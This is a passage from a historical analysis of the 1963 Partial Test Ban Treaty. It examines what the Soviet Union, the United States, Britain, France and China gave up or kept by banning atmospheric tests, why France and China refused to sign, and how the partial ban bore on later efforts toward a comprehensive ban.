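Sakharov tried again in July 1961, when Khrushchev told a meeting of nuclear scientists that tests would resume. According to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, he passed Khrushchev a note warning that ending the moratorium would help the Americans by letting them improve their own weapons. At dinner, Khrushchev spent half an hour telling Sakharov to leave politics to the politicians. He said that the Soviet Union could not allow itself to carry out fewer tests than the United States and had to negotiate from strength.

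According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov also told the meeting that new tests would achieve little technically. Khrushchev's answer suggests that technical results weren't his only reason for testing. Some of the explosions were meant to impress other governments, and a country can stop testing for that purpose without losing any knowledge.

The largest of them, in October 1961, combined both purposes. The bomb had a design yield of more than 100 megatons, but Sakharov halved it to reduce the fallout and believed that the test would keep its scientific value. If he was right, Soviet designers learned most of what they needed for a 100-megaton weapon without exploding one.

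In September 1962 Sakharov failed to stop a test that he considered technically pointless. According to sakharov.space, he had agreed on a plan to hold back the second of two tests, but officials secretly brought the second test forward so that he could not interfere. His account suggests that the Soviet Union may not have had a military need for every one of its 78 atmospheric tests that year.

Other Soviet designers wanted the treaty that Kennedy got. Viktor Adamskii, who worked at Sakharov's laboratory, later described how he and his colleagues urged the government to accept a ban on all but underground tests because they were worried about fallout. The American Institute of Physics credits Sakharov with finally convincing the leadership, which is probably too generous, since Khrushchev had several other reasons by then. But the designers would hardly have campaigned for this ban if they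 had thought it would cripple their work.

Soviet officials also played down in public how much the treaty restricted them. When China attacked it, they answered that the Soviet Union remained free to test underground and to build more weapons. Kennedy had reassured American senators in much the same way. Neither statement is strong evidence, because both governments were trying to calm critics who thought they had given away too much.

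Fulbright thought the tests of 1961 and 1962 had convinced Soviet scientists that they were roughly equal to the Americans in many critical areas. He admitted this was speculation, but it fits the Chiefs' assessment. The Soviet Union had probably learned a great deal from its atmospheric tests and had less to learn from further ones. Its difficulty was that it had hardly begun to test underground.

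### Britain and the Nevada site

Britain gave up the least. It had not tested in the atmosphere since 1958, and an agreement with the United States that year led to the two countries sharing weapon designs and to British underground tests in Nevada, the first two in March and December 1962.

In April 1963 Britain agreed to buy American Polaris missiles for its submarines, and it needed a new warhead for them. British designers tested one underground in Nevada in 1964 and 1965. One test failed because of a fault in an American part, and they had to repeat it. The successful design saved 166 kilograms of plutonium across the Polaris force. Britain then went nine years without a test.

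Britain had almost no further need for atmospheric tests, but it depended on the United States for the alternative, underground testing. Every British test in Nevada required the American president's approval.

### When each side offered and refused

If a government accepts a ban only after finishing its tests, we would expect it to refuse while it still has tests planned and agree soon after completing them. The record fits this pattern fairly well.

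On 13 April 1959, Eisenhower offered a ban on atmospheric tests up to an altitude of 50 kilometres. The United States had carried out 62 atmospheric tests the year before, but by then it and the Soviet Union were both observing a moratorium on testing. Khrushchev refused and asked for a comprehensive ban. Since the Soviet Union had already paused its tests, an unfinished series doesn't explain his refusal very well.

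In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would ban atmospheric tests and the larger underground ones. The National Security Archive shows that the Soviet government accepted the idea on the condition that there was also a moratorium on the smaller underground tests, although Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records a refusal. The Soviet government was apparently willing to stop testing in the atmosphere as long as the Americans could not continue underground.

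The clearest case came in September 1961, when the Soviet Union had just resumed testing. On 3 September, Kennedy and Macmillan (1961), in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement*, proposed that the three powers stop all atmospheric tests that produced fallout, "effective immediately". The United States was not ready to begin such tests, and that summer Kennedy had been preparing for tests no earlier than 1962. If the Soviet Union had accepted, it would have had to give up most of a series it had already prepared.

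Khrushchev turned the offer down on 9 September. He called it a "dishonest deal" because, he said, the Americans had been preparing to test underground and would improve their weapons that way. He also complained that France could keep testing and share the results with its NATO allies. Khrushchev had a point about underground tests. Two days after making the offer, Kennedy had told Macmillan in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* that he was resuming them because the only answer to their proposal had been more Soviet explosions.

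The Americans and British offered a partial ban again in August 1962, when the United States was in the middle of a series of atmospheric tests that it could expect to finish before any treaty took effect. Kennedy wrote in *Letter from President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan, September 7* that American atmospheric tests would end in early November and that Soviet tests would probably continue for about as long. He thought there might then be "a renewed opportunity for some agreement". Underground tests would continue routinely, though he was prepared to interrupt them for a while if it helped.

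Kennedy and Khrushchev were both thinking about what would come after the tests. Kennedy had suggested working out an agreement by 1 January 1963, and Khrushchev replied at the end of September that he had studied the idea with interest (Khrushchev, 1962, *Khrushchev to Kennedy*). Both countries completed their atmospheric series in 1962.

None of the American offers required the United States to interrupt important atmospheric work. But if Khrushchev had accepted Kennedy's 1961 offer, the United States would have given up the 39 atmospheric tests it carried out in 1962, which the military wanted. Kennedy was prepared to lose them as long as the Soviet Union lost more.

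The Soviet Union refused a partial ban in 1961 and 1962, during the two largest atmospheric test series in history, and accepted one after both were over. Better underground technique can't explain the change, because the Soviet Union had tried only two underground tests. It had finished much of its atmospheric work, which seems to have made the ban acceptable but doesn't explain why Khrushchev waited until July 1963. He was still asking for a comprehensive ban in the first half of that year. His quarrel with China and his failure to agree with Kennedy about inspections better explain the timing.

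### Design, high yields and effects

Bomb designers could still develop new weapons without atmospheric tests. They used underground tests to develop the B61 bomb, which is still in the American arsenal, and the warheads for the Poseidon and Trident submarine missiles and the British Polaris force. According to Fedchenko, the yields of the B61's versions reportedly range from a few kilotons to 300 kilotons.

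In July 1963 the Chiefs had warned that the United States would struggle to improve weapons of up to 10 megatons unless it could find somewhere to explode megaton devices underground. It found a site on Amchitka, an island off Alaska, and exploded a warhead of nearly 5 megatons there in November 1971. The warhead was for Spartan, a missile meant to destroy incoming warheads above the atmosphere.

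Zhou was largely right that the leading powers no longer needed atmospheric tests to design weapons. They were still designing weapons and needed hundreds more tests, but they could do these underground. A ban that also covered underground tests would have constrained them far more.

The largest bombs had no practical substitute. The engineers' rule for containing an explosion gives these depths:

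| Yield | Depth needed |
|---|---|
| 5 megatons | 400 × 5,000^(1/3) ≈ 6,800 feet |
| 10 megatons | 400 × 10,000^(1/3) ≈ 8,600 feet |
| 100 megatons | 400 × 100,000^(1/3) ≈ 18,600 feet |

Testing a 100-megaton bomb underground would have required a shaft about three and a half miles deep and wide enough for an enormous device. But neither superpower lost much by forgoing tests of that size. The Soviet Union had already tested a 100-megaton design at half its yield, and the Joint Chiefs did not think the United States needed such a bomb.

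Zhou's view is weakest for weapons effects. Tests in underground tunnels were useful for studying what radiation does to a satellite or a warhead, but they could not reproduce the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion or show how long such an explosion would blind a real radar. The Soviet Union probably knew more about these effects than the United States did, but the Chiefs thought both countries would have to build missile defences without tests that would have improved them.

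The United States deployed Spartan in North Dakota in 1975 and shut the site down within months. It had never exploded a Spartan warhead at its intended altitude, and critics doubted that the system's radars could work through the blackout. The system had other problems, including its cost and a 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Still, the armed forces deployed an important weapon that they could not test properly, and Zhou's account leaves out this kind of loss.

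By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had most of what they wanted from atmospheric tests, and could get much of the rest underground. The more literal translation of Zhou's phrase, "the main data", therefore describes their position better than "no longer needed". The Americans knowingly gave up some useful knowledge about weapons effects, and their military chiefs accepted this because they expected political gains and kept the means to resume atmospheric tests.

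## Why France and China refused, and whether the ban held latecomers back

When the three powers signed the treaty in August 1963, China had never tested a bomb. France had tested eight, four in the open air and four underground, all in the Algerian Sahara. The United States and the Soviet Union had together conducted more than 400 atmospheric tests. China and France both complained about this imbalance, but each also had reasons for refusing to sign that had little to do with testing.

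### China's counter-proposal

On 31 July 1963, six days after negotiators initialled the treaty, the Chinese government denounced it as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" (quoted in *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests*, The China Quarterly, 1965).

China also had its own plan, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* summarises. All countries would renounce nuclear weapons and destroy those they had, along with the means of delivering them. As first steps, they would close their military bases abroad, stop trading in nuclear weapons and the data for making them, and create nuclear-free zones, one of which would include the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. They would also end all nuclear tests, including underground ones. Zhou wrote to the world's heads of government to propose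 a conference on the plan.

Zhou's proposal would have required the superpowers to give up their whole arsenals and China to give up a bomb it had not yet built. He can hardly have expected the superpowers to agree. But his demand to end underground tests drew attention to the kind of testing the leading nuclear powers had kept.

Banning underground tests as well would probably not have persuaded China to sign. In November 1964, five weeks after China's first test, the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* made clear that the country would reject even a treaty that banned all tests. China was in the middle of a test programme by then, so the editorial doesn't prove that it would have refused a comprehensive ban in July 1963, though such a ban would have left it with no legal way to test.

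Taiwan gave Beijing another reason to stay out. Taiwan's Nationalist government, which still held China's seat at the United Nations, joined the treaty on 23 August 1963. A week later *People's Daily* wrote that if Beijing had signed, it would have fallen into a "two Chinas" trap. Beijing claimed Taiwan as its own territory, so this was a serious obstacle, but it arose three weeks after China had refused to join.

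In mid-August Peking Radio accused Washington and Moscow of using the treaty "to bind China hand and foot". The State Department dismissed the accusation as propaganda, according to the NZPA-Reuter report *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. But Kennedy had told his National Security Council in January that the main purpose of the talks was to halt or delay China's bomb. China's accusation was therefore closer to the truth about American aims than the State Department's denial, though the treaty could not bind China, which hadn't signed it.

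### The quarrel with Moscow

China's leaders had already learned not to rely on Soviet help. By their account, on 20 June 1959 the Soviet Union cancelled its 1957 agreement to help China with the bomb. Time reported in August 1963 that the Chinese were calling this a "gift" from Khrushchev to Eisenhower before their meeting at Camp David.

The Soviet government answered with a long statement on 20 August. NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs* quotes its argument that two or three bombs would exhaust China's economy without solving its problem. The Soviet government also said that its power already protected China, but this cannot have reassured the Chinese government, which had just accused Moscow of betrayal.

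In September, a second reply, the Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963), described the treaty as imposing "identical obligations on all the parties", with no military advantage for anyone. The rules were the same for everyone, but some countries lost more under them than others.

The Soviet government then came close to admitting this. When China argued that the Americans led in underground testing, Moscow replied that Soviet nuclear strength rested mainly on other kinds of weapons, which nobody perfected underground and in which it was ahead. It presumably meant very large bombs, where the American Joint Chiefs also thought the Soviet Union led. Soviet officials had reason to boast, since China was accusing them of weakening the communist countries, but part of their defense of the treaty was that it left their lead intact.

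They also claimed that without the treaty, more atmospheric tests would have followed in 1963 or soon afterwards. If so, the treaty required a bigger change in behaviour than it seemed to in the quiet summer of 1963. But Moscow didn't say which country would have tested, or why.

The Soviet reply was more effective when it addressed China's inconsistency. Mao Zedong, China's leader, had signed a 1957 declaration calling for an immediate end to nuclear tests as a first step towards disarmament. According to Moscow, China's new disarmament plan consisted of old Soviet proposals that Beijing had recently called illusions. China had changed its attitude to a test ban after it lost Soviet help and decided to build the bomb alone.

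### Six tests to a hydrogen bomb

China exploded its first bomb on a steel tower in the Xinjiang desert on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, repeated the charge that the treaty was a fraud meant to preserve a nuclear monopoly. It correctly noted that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since signing. It also promised that China would never use nuclear weapons first.

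China needed only 32 months to get from this bomb to a full hydrogen bomb. It carried out six tests, all in the open:

| Date | How China set it off | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|
| October 1964 | On a tower | 22 kilotons |
| May 1965 | Dropped from an aircraft | 35 kilotons |
| May 1966 | Dropped from an aircraft | 220 kilotons |
| October 1966 | On a missile in flight | 12 kilotons |
| December 1966 | On a tower | 122 kilotons |
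| June 1967 | Dropped from an aircraft | 3.3 megatons |

The third bomb contained some fusion fuel but was not a true hydrogen bomb. The fifth was a reduced version of a new two-stage design, and the sixth was the same design at full size.

China could in principle have done some of this underground. By the rule engineers later used to contain explosions, the first bomb needed a depth of about 1,100 feet and the fifth about 2,000. The missile test had no underground equivalent. The last test would have required

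400 × 3,300^(1/3) ≈ 6,000 feet,

which is more than a mile. A country could skip the full-size explosion if it trusted its calculations from the smaller one, but the armed forces would then have to accept an untested weapon.

China didn't test underground until September 1969, more than two years after it tested a hydrogen bomb. If it had kept to the treaty from the start, it would have had to learn how to contain and measure an underground explosion before it could test even its simplest design. That would probably have taken years. The ban would therefore have seriously handicapped China, as Zhou claimed, but China avoided this by refusing to sign.

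### De Gaulle's refusal

France's president, Charles de Gaulle, announced at a press conference on 29 July 1963 that France would not sign. Time's *Cold War* quotes him as saying that the Moscow agreement "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us". He said France would acquire the same means of destruction as the other powers, because without them it would no longer control its own security and independence. He suggested that four powers meet to discuss practical disarmament, such as dismantling the missiles and aircraft that carried nuclear weapons.

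De Gaulle was ruder on a later tour of the Rhône valley. Time's *France* reports him saying that many countries had signed because they had no means of testing anyway, and comparing this to "asking someone not to swim across the Channel". He was right about most signers, but India, Israel and Pakistan all signed and later built bombs.

In October, the French foreign ministry explained the refusal more fully to its posts abroad in *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963). The ministry said France would not join because the treaty was not real disarmament, as it destroyed no weapons, limited none and left the leading nuclear powers free to improve theirs underground. It also noted that the Americans admitted to having tens of thousands of warheads and were keeping their Pacific bases ready in case they wanted to resume atmospheric tests.

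The circular also argued, much as Zhou had, that the Americans and the Soviet Union had carried out so many powerful tests that they could now stop testing in the atmosphere without endangering their security. The French used this both to complain and to reassure people that, if the superpowers no longer needed such tests, a small French programme gave them no reason to start again.

France and China belonged to opposing alliances, so their officials' agreement on this point is some evidence that they were right. But both governments wanted to keep testing, and neither knew what American weapon designers still hoped to learn. Their agreement is better evidence of how latecomers saw the treaty than of what the leading powers needed.

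### Kennedy's offer

Kennedy tried to give France a substitute for its atmospheric tests. According to the Office of the Historian, he had told the French government before the Moscow talks that a test ban would have to take account of its needs. On 25 July 1963, the American ambassador delivered a private letter to de Gaulle. In *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, Kennedy acknowledged that signing would end one way of getting information about nuclear weapons, but said the United States was willing to "explore alternatives" that might make French tests in the three banned environments unnecessary.

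George Ball, the under secretary of state, had advised against this three days earlier in *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*. He first gave the arguments for an offer: de Gaulle would certainly refuse to sign without the information he expected to get from tests, French testing might then give the Soviet Union an excuse to leave the treaty, and it seemed unfair to help Britain and not France.

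Ball doubted the Soviet Union would leave the treaty over a French test, since it seemed to want the treaty badly. He thought it would object more strongly to American help for France, and that China would then press Moscow for similar help. He expected West Germany to resent having to forgo nuclear weapons while its neighbour received American assistance. He thought poorer countries would find the United States hypocritical for opposing the spread of nuclear weapons while helping a former colonial power acquire them. Ball also thought de Gaulle wanted his own bombs mainly so that he could defy American policy.

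If Kennedy insisted on making an offer, Ball wanted him to state clearly that France would have to place its nuclear force under NATO, on terms at least as firm as those Britain had accepted for its Polaris missiles. Kennedy left that condition out. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* shows that his ambassador in Paris, Charles Bohlen, worried about the "fuzziness" of the letter, but that Kennedy and his advisers decided not to make it more precise. They also removed a sentence about the unity of the alliance because Kennedy thought any mention of allies would annoy de Gaulle.

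The offer did not change de Gaulle's mind. Macmillan had written to him on the same day as Kennedy, and a week later told Parliament that he had received no reply (Hansard, 1963). At a press conference, Kennedy said that American law allowed him to share nuclear information with France. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* reports that he connected such help with the organisation of NATO's defences, and recalled that France had already rejected Polaris missiles on similar terms.

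De Gaulle was building a bomb so that France would not depend on the Americans, but the Americans would help him build it only if he gave up some of that independence. In August, Ball (1963) concluded in *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* that de Gaulle would accept help only if it came without political conditions. Ball thought that helping on those terms would damage American interests.

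De Gaulle also did not need to bargain. A country bound by a ban might accept many conditions in exchange for a substitute, but France could refuse the treaty and run the tests itself. Kennedy's offer therefore had to be nearly as useful as the tests and come with very few conditions.

### Why France went back to testing in the air

France carried out four underground tests before the treaty, twice as many as either the Soviet Union or Britain. It held them in tunnels under a granite mountain at In Ekker in the Sahara, beginning in November 1961. A latecomer could therefore master underground testing early, though not easily. During the second test, in May 1962, the tunnel plug failed and a radioactive cloud escaped over the observers, including two government ministers.

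France carried out 13 underground tests in the Sahara by February 1966, with yields up to a little over 100 kilotons. That July it began testing in the atmosphere over Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia, even though the leading nuclear powers were moving their tests underground.

The Évian accords of March 1962, which ended the Algerian war, allowed France to use its test sites in the Sahara for only five more years. In July 1962, while the Americans were themselves testing over the Pacific, the French defence council decided to build a new range in Polynesia. The treaty did not cause the move, because it came a year after that decision.

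That explains the new site but not the return to atmospheric tests. The circular doesn't give a reason either, but the size of the weapons suggests one. France wanted a hydrogen bomb, and the one it exploded in August 1968, hanging from a balloon over the atoll of Fangataufa, yielded 2.6 megatons. The burial rule gives

400 × 2,600^(1/3) ≈ 5,500 feet.

To test underground, France would have needed a wide shaft a mile deep on a remote atoll where it had never drilled for a test. The Americans, who had far more experience, did not explode a bomb of nearly 5 megatons underground until 1971. An atmospheric test over open ocean was quicker, and France had signed nothing that forbade it.

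The French foreign ministry insisted that testing in Polynesia would be safe. It argued that France had more reason than anyone to take precautions, because 30,000 French citizens lived there, and pointed out that the British had tested about 100 kilometres from a town in Australia. But it admitted that governments around the Pacific were worried about fallout.

France later showed that underground testing in the Pacific was possible. In June 1975 it began exploding bombs in shafts drilled into the volcanic rock beneath the atolls, at yields well below a megaton. If France had signed in 1963, it could probably have developed ordinary fission bombs in the Sahara without much difficulty, but its hydrogen bomb would have been harder to test underground.

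### How long each power tested in the air

A comparison of all five programmes gives some idea of whether the treaty slowed the two that stayed out.

| Country | First test | First two-stage hydrogen bomb | Years between them | Last atmospheric test | Years from first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7.3 | 1962 | 17.3 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | 6.2 | 1962 | 13.3 |
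| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5.1 | 1958 | 6.0 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8.5 | 1974 | 14.6 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 2.7 | 1980 | 16.0 |

The American date for the last test leaves out the 1963 safety experiments. Britain stopped early partly because the Americans began sharing their weapon designs.

China was the fastest of the five nuclear powers to develop a hydrogen bomb, although it started testing after the treaty and had lost its foreign help. France was the slowest, though the ban does not seem to have been the reason. France remained free to test, but its physicists had no workable two-stage design until 1967, and the plant at Pierrelatte that would supply the highly enriched uranium was behind schedule in 1963.

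France and China also tested in the atmosphere for about as long as the superpowers had. By 1974 France had tested its hydrogen bomb and its missile warheads, much as the leading powers had by 1963. That June the French president's office announced that the programme was far enough along for France to move its tests underground after one more summer in the atmosphere. In effect, France gave up atmospheric tests when it largely no longer needed them.

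### What refusing cost

Refusing to sign did China and France less political harm than the treaty's supporters had hoped. In 1963 Albania, North Korea and North Vietnam were the only countries that formally joined China in refusing. The Soviet government mocked Chinese delegates at a meeting of Asian and African movements in Cyprus for not daring to vote against a resolution supporting the treaty. France was isolated among its allies, and Time magazine wrote that West Germany's signature particularly galled de Gaulle.

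But Khrushchev only partly succeeded in turning poorer countries against a Chinese bomb. Japan expressed deep regret at China's first test, which took place during the Tokyo Olympics, while officials from Pakistan, Indonesia and Ghana praised it as an achievement for Asia or for non-white countries. The treaty may have embarrassed China but did not make it an outcast, and Beijing took over the Chinese seat at the United Nations in 1971.

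The refusals did not break the treaty either. In July 1963 Kennedy's advisers were worried enough to ask Moscow not to comment if de Gaulle refused to sign, and to warn that if it did, the United States would say something similar about China. They also agreed to reconsider American membership if a Chinese test seemed imminent, but when China tested, the United States stayed in. France and China went on to carry out more than 60 atmospheric tests between them, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not resume theirs.

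The Chinese bomb gave the three powers a respectable reason to withdraw from the treaty, but they stayed. This suggests that they no longer badly needed atmospheric tests, though they also had other reasons to stay. A first Chinese bomb posed little immediate danger to either superpower, and whichever of them left would have given its main rival an excuse to resume atmospheric tests too.

### The World Court cases

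France faced the worst consequences in the Pacific. By the early 1970s trade unions in Australia and New Zealand were boycotting French ships and goods, and in 1973 New Zealand sent a frigate with a cabinet minister on board to protest near Mururoa.

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand also took France to the International Court of Justice. France had never joined the 1963 treaty, so they could not accuse it of a breach. Australia argued that fallout on its territory violated its sovereignty, and that a general rule of international law now forbade atmospheric tests even by countries that had not signed the treaty. It could cite the treaty as evidence of this rule, since more than 100 states had accepted the ban.

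France denied that the court had jurisdiction and did not take part in the case. In June 1973 the judges voted 8 to 6 to order that, while the case continued, France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries. France went ahead with its tests that summer and again in 1974.

French leaders then said publicly several times that the 1974 test series would be their last in the atmosphere. On 20 December 1974 the court ruled by 9 votes to 6 that these statements legally bound France. It reasoned that Australia and New Zealand had got what they wanted, so there was nothing left to decide. Several dissenting judges objected that Australia had also asked the court to declare the tests illegal, and that a promise to stop did not settle that question.

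The court therefore never decided whether the ban applied to countries outside the treaty. The cases may have influenced France by adding to the protests and turning a political statement into a legal obligation. But France also had a new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, and most of the test results it wanted. China did not accept the court's jurisdiction and stopped in 1980 without facing a case. This suggests that a country could give up atmospheric tests without a lawsuit once it had less use for them.

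### Signers that built bombs

India joined the treaty in 1963 and exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974 in a shaft at Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert. India called the explosion peaceful, but the treaty's rules were the same for peaceful explosions and weapons tests. The test was legal under the treaty because India carried it out underground and no other country showed that debris had crossed a border.

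Having to test underground did not hinder India much. It buried the device only about 350 feet deep and put the yield at 12 kilotons, though some outside experts thought it was lower. American engineers would have wanted a depth of about 900 feet for a 12-kiloton test. The ground above collapsed into a crater, and India reported no dangerous release of radioactivity.

India had reason to want a bomb from October 1964, when China tested one, but did not test its own device until 1974. Other causes explain the delay better than the treaty does. India's leaders disagreed about whether to build a bomb at all, and Homi Bhabha, the scientist who pressed hardest for the option, died in a plane crash in 1966. The plutonium for the test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation after the test, so India's promises about that reactor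 caused it more trouble than the 1963 treaty did.

Pakistan tested underground in 1998, two weeks after India's second round of tests. Israel joined the treaty and built an arsenal without any confirmed test, though experts still disagree about whether a flash that an American satellite detected over the southern ocean in 1979 was a nuclear test. South Africa also joined and built six simple uranium bombs. It drilled test shafts in the Kalahari but never conducted a full nuclear test, and it later dismantled the bombs.

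These four countries show why Macmillan had worried about leaving underground tests out of the ban. None had to break the treaty to build a bomb, and at least one and probably two of them built one without testing it. The Americans had not tested the uranium bomb they dropped on Hiroshima, because they were confident that its simple design would work.

### Did expensive tests slow anyone down?

The historian Richard Rhodes holds that the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. Ball had hoped for a similar effect in July 1963, when he wrote that if the Americans withheld their help, "delay and mounting cost" would put pressure on de Gaulle to cooperate with the alliance. French voters complained about the expense, but de Gaulle kept building nuclear weapons.

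This kind of pressure works poorly against a first bomb. The bomb is usually small, so a shaft several hundred feet deep may be enough to test it underground, and an experienced crew can drill one in weeks. By comparison, China took about six years to build its uranium plant at Lanzhou and produce enough material for a bomb. The French foreign ministry likewise said in its circular that technical and financial limits on building a nuclear industry would keep the number of new nuclear powers small.

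The best evidence that the treaty stopped a country would be a government that had the material for a bomb, intended to test it, and gave up because it could not test in the atmosphere. Sweden is perhaps the nearest case. It had studied nuclear weapons since the 1940s, joined the treaty, and abandoned the idea later in the 1960s. But the ban was at most one of several reasons, since a bomb would have taken money from the rest of the armed forces, many Swedes opposed it, and the government expected some protection from the West in a war.

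Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but the actual number was six or seven, depending on how one counts India. Alliances, cost and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 were the main reasons the number stayed low. The 1963 treaty may have helped the superpowers negotiate that later agreement, but this was a political effect, unrelated to the cost of digging shafts for underground tests.

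Rhodes's argument is more convincing about what comes after the first bomb. A country that must test underground will probably carry out fewer tests and find large hydrogen bombs harder to develop. India said one of the devices it tested in 1998 was a hydrogen bomb, but foreign seismologists doubted the announced yield, and a senior Indian scientist later said it had fallen well short. By contrast, China's sixth test, in the open air, had a yield of 3.3 megatons.

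Even here, the treaty's effect is hard to separate from other causes. India waited 24 years between its first and second rounds of tests because of foreign pressure and its own leaders' doubts, although the treaty allowed underground tests throughout. North Korea never joined the treaty, yet it conducted all six of its tests underground between 2006 and 2017, the last well over 100 kilotons. An atmospheric test would have given foreign laboratories plenty of debris to analyse and could have spread fallout over China, North Korea's only major ally.

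## Did the partial ban help or delay a full one?

In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the three powers promised to seek an end to all nuclear tests. A treaty banning all tests took another 33 years to produce and is still not in force. If the partial ban made a full one easier to reach, it may have been worth having even if the leading powers gave up little, but their small sacrifice is more troubling if the partial ban made a full one harder to reach.

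Kennedy called the treaty a first step on a journey that might be a thousand miles long. Kimball and Boese agree that it set a precedent for later treaties and showed that bitter enemies could make a deal. But they think it unexpectedly weakened public pressure for a comprehensive ban, because it ended the most visible and objectionable part of the arms race.

### How a partial ban could get in the way

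Fallout gave people far from the test sites a personal reason to object to testing. Once the superpowers moved their tests underground, most people didn't notice them. Peace groups in Britain and the United States shrank in the mid-1960s, though the Vietnam War also drew many of their members away. And in the Harris poll, few Americans had given fallout as their reason for wanting a test ban.

The best evidence that visible contamination mattered comes from Kazakhstan. In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from underground tests at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, and the poet Olzhas Suleimenov called a protest that grew into a mass movement. Kazakhstan's president closed the site in August 1991. Governments that kept their tests contained and out of sight probably escaped some of this pressure.

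Kennedy also strengthened the opponents of a full ban, because the safeguards he accepted to win over the Joint Chiefs supported laboratories whose staff and budgets depended on testing. President Carter negotiated with the Soviet Union and Britain over a comprehensive ban in the late 1970s. In *克林顿政府对中国核试验可能产生的影响*, an article on what Bill Clinton's presidency might mean for Chinese testing, Shen Dingli (1993) says that weapons laboratory officials obstructed Carter's effort because they wanted tests to keep the arsenal reliable. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 might have ended the talks anyway.

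The partial ban could have delayed a full one and still been a good bargain. Suppose that ending atmospheric tests was worth 20 points and ending all tests was worth 100. Without a partial ban, a chance *p* of a full ban was worth 100*p* points. With a partial ban, the world had 20 points for certain and a chance *q* of the other 80. The partial ban did net harm only if

20 + 80*q* < 100*p*.

If *p* was 50 per cent, the partial ban did net harm if it reduced the chance of a full ban to below 37.5 per cent. But if *p* was below 20 per cent, the partial ban could not have done net harm, even if it permanently ruled out a full one.

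The numbers are invented, but *p* was probably low in July 1963. Khrushchev would not accept any inspections, and the Senate was very unlikely to approve a comprehensive ban without them. Five years of talks had failed while public alarm about fallout was at its height, so more alarm might not have been enough.

### The limit of 150 kilotons

The superpowers' next agreement on testing, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 3 July 1974, was modest. They agreed not to test weapons underground at yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit applied only from 31 March 1976, and the Americans used the interval to test several bombs well above it. Designers could also test a large weapon at reduced yield. The American W88 warhead, which entered service in the late 1980s, has a reported yield of 475 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

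The Senate did not approve even this limit for 16 years. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon, in a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, describes the treaty as mired in arguments over Soviet cheating. Part of the problem was how to measure yield from abroad. An explosion's seismic magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield. But the hard rock at Semipalatinsk transmitted tremors better than the rock in Nevada, so Soviet tests looked bigger than they were. If the rock added 0.3 to the magnitude, an analyst who used the Nevada scale would overestimate the yield by a factor of

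10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.5,

and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of about 375.

In 1988 each superpower let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. Khrushchev had refused this kind of access, but Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, allowed it. The 1974 treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. In the meantime each country carried out about 300 more underground tests, according to *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP.

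### How the testing stopped

The arms race had continued with underground tests. By Shen's figures, American strategic warheads rose from 5,239 in 1970 to 12,646 in 1990, and Soviet warheads from 2,216 to 11,012.

The end of the Cold War stopped the tests. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990 and announced a moratorium a year later. France suspended its tests in April 1992. President George H. W. Bush's administration still wanted to continue testing, but that summer Congress voted to stop, by 237 votes to 167 in the House and 68 to 26 in the Senate. The measure was part of a bill that also funded a large particle accelerator in Texas. Shen thinks Bush signed the bill that October because he needed Texas votes in the coming election. Britain, which tested in Nevada, had to stop too.

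The law imposed a nine-month pause, then allowed up to 15 more tests before September 1996, when testing would stop permanently unless another country tested after that date. President Clinton never used the 15. So Congress stopped American testing before the military was ready, which counts against the idea that leaders give up only what they no longer need. But the military may have needed few more tests. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, had calculated that four would be enough to make the remaining warheads safe.

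The 1963 treaty gave other countries a way to keep asking for a full ban. At the conference on amending the treaty in January 1991, they voted 74 to 2 to continue work on how to verify such a ban, with the United States and Britain against. The treaty may also have influenced countries that had rejected it. China denounced the ban on above-ground tests as a fraud in 1963, but Shen cites a report that in 1985 it cancelled an above-ground test it had already prepared, out of concern for the environment.

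### China's objection returns

In 1963 Zhou demanded an end to all tests, including underground ones. Thirty years later, when the Americans were ready to discuss a full ban, Chinese weapons experts complained that it too could preserve the leading nuclear powers' advantage.

They made this complaint to six American specialists who visited Beijing in June 1993. *The Comprehensive Test Ban*, the record kept by NRDC, the American environmental group that sponsored the visit, summarises their position. They compared about 1,000 American tests with China's 38, and objected that Washington wanted 15 more for the safety of its own weapons and then expected everyone to stop on its timetable. They argued that a comprehensive ban should be a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons, and that no country should use it to limit others while preserving its own superiority.

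Christopher Paine of the American delegation agreed that, in fairness, the United States should stop testing first, but said that politically everyone would probably have to stop together. Another American, the physicist Richard Garwin, pointed out that a country with a small arsenal could keep it reliable by rebuilding its old designs every ten years or so. This addressed the worry about maintaining weapons but did little for a country that wanted better ones.

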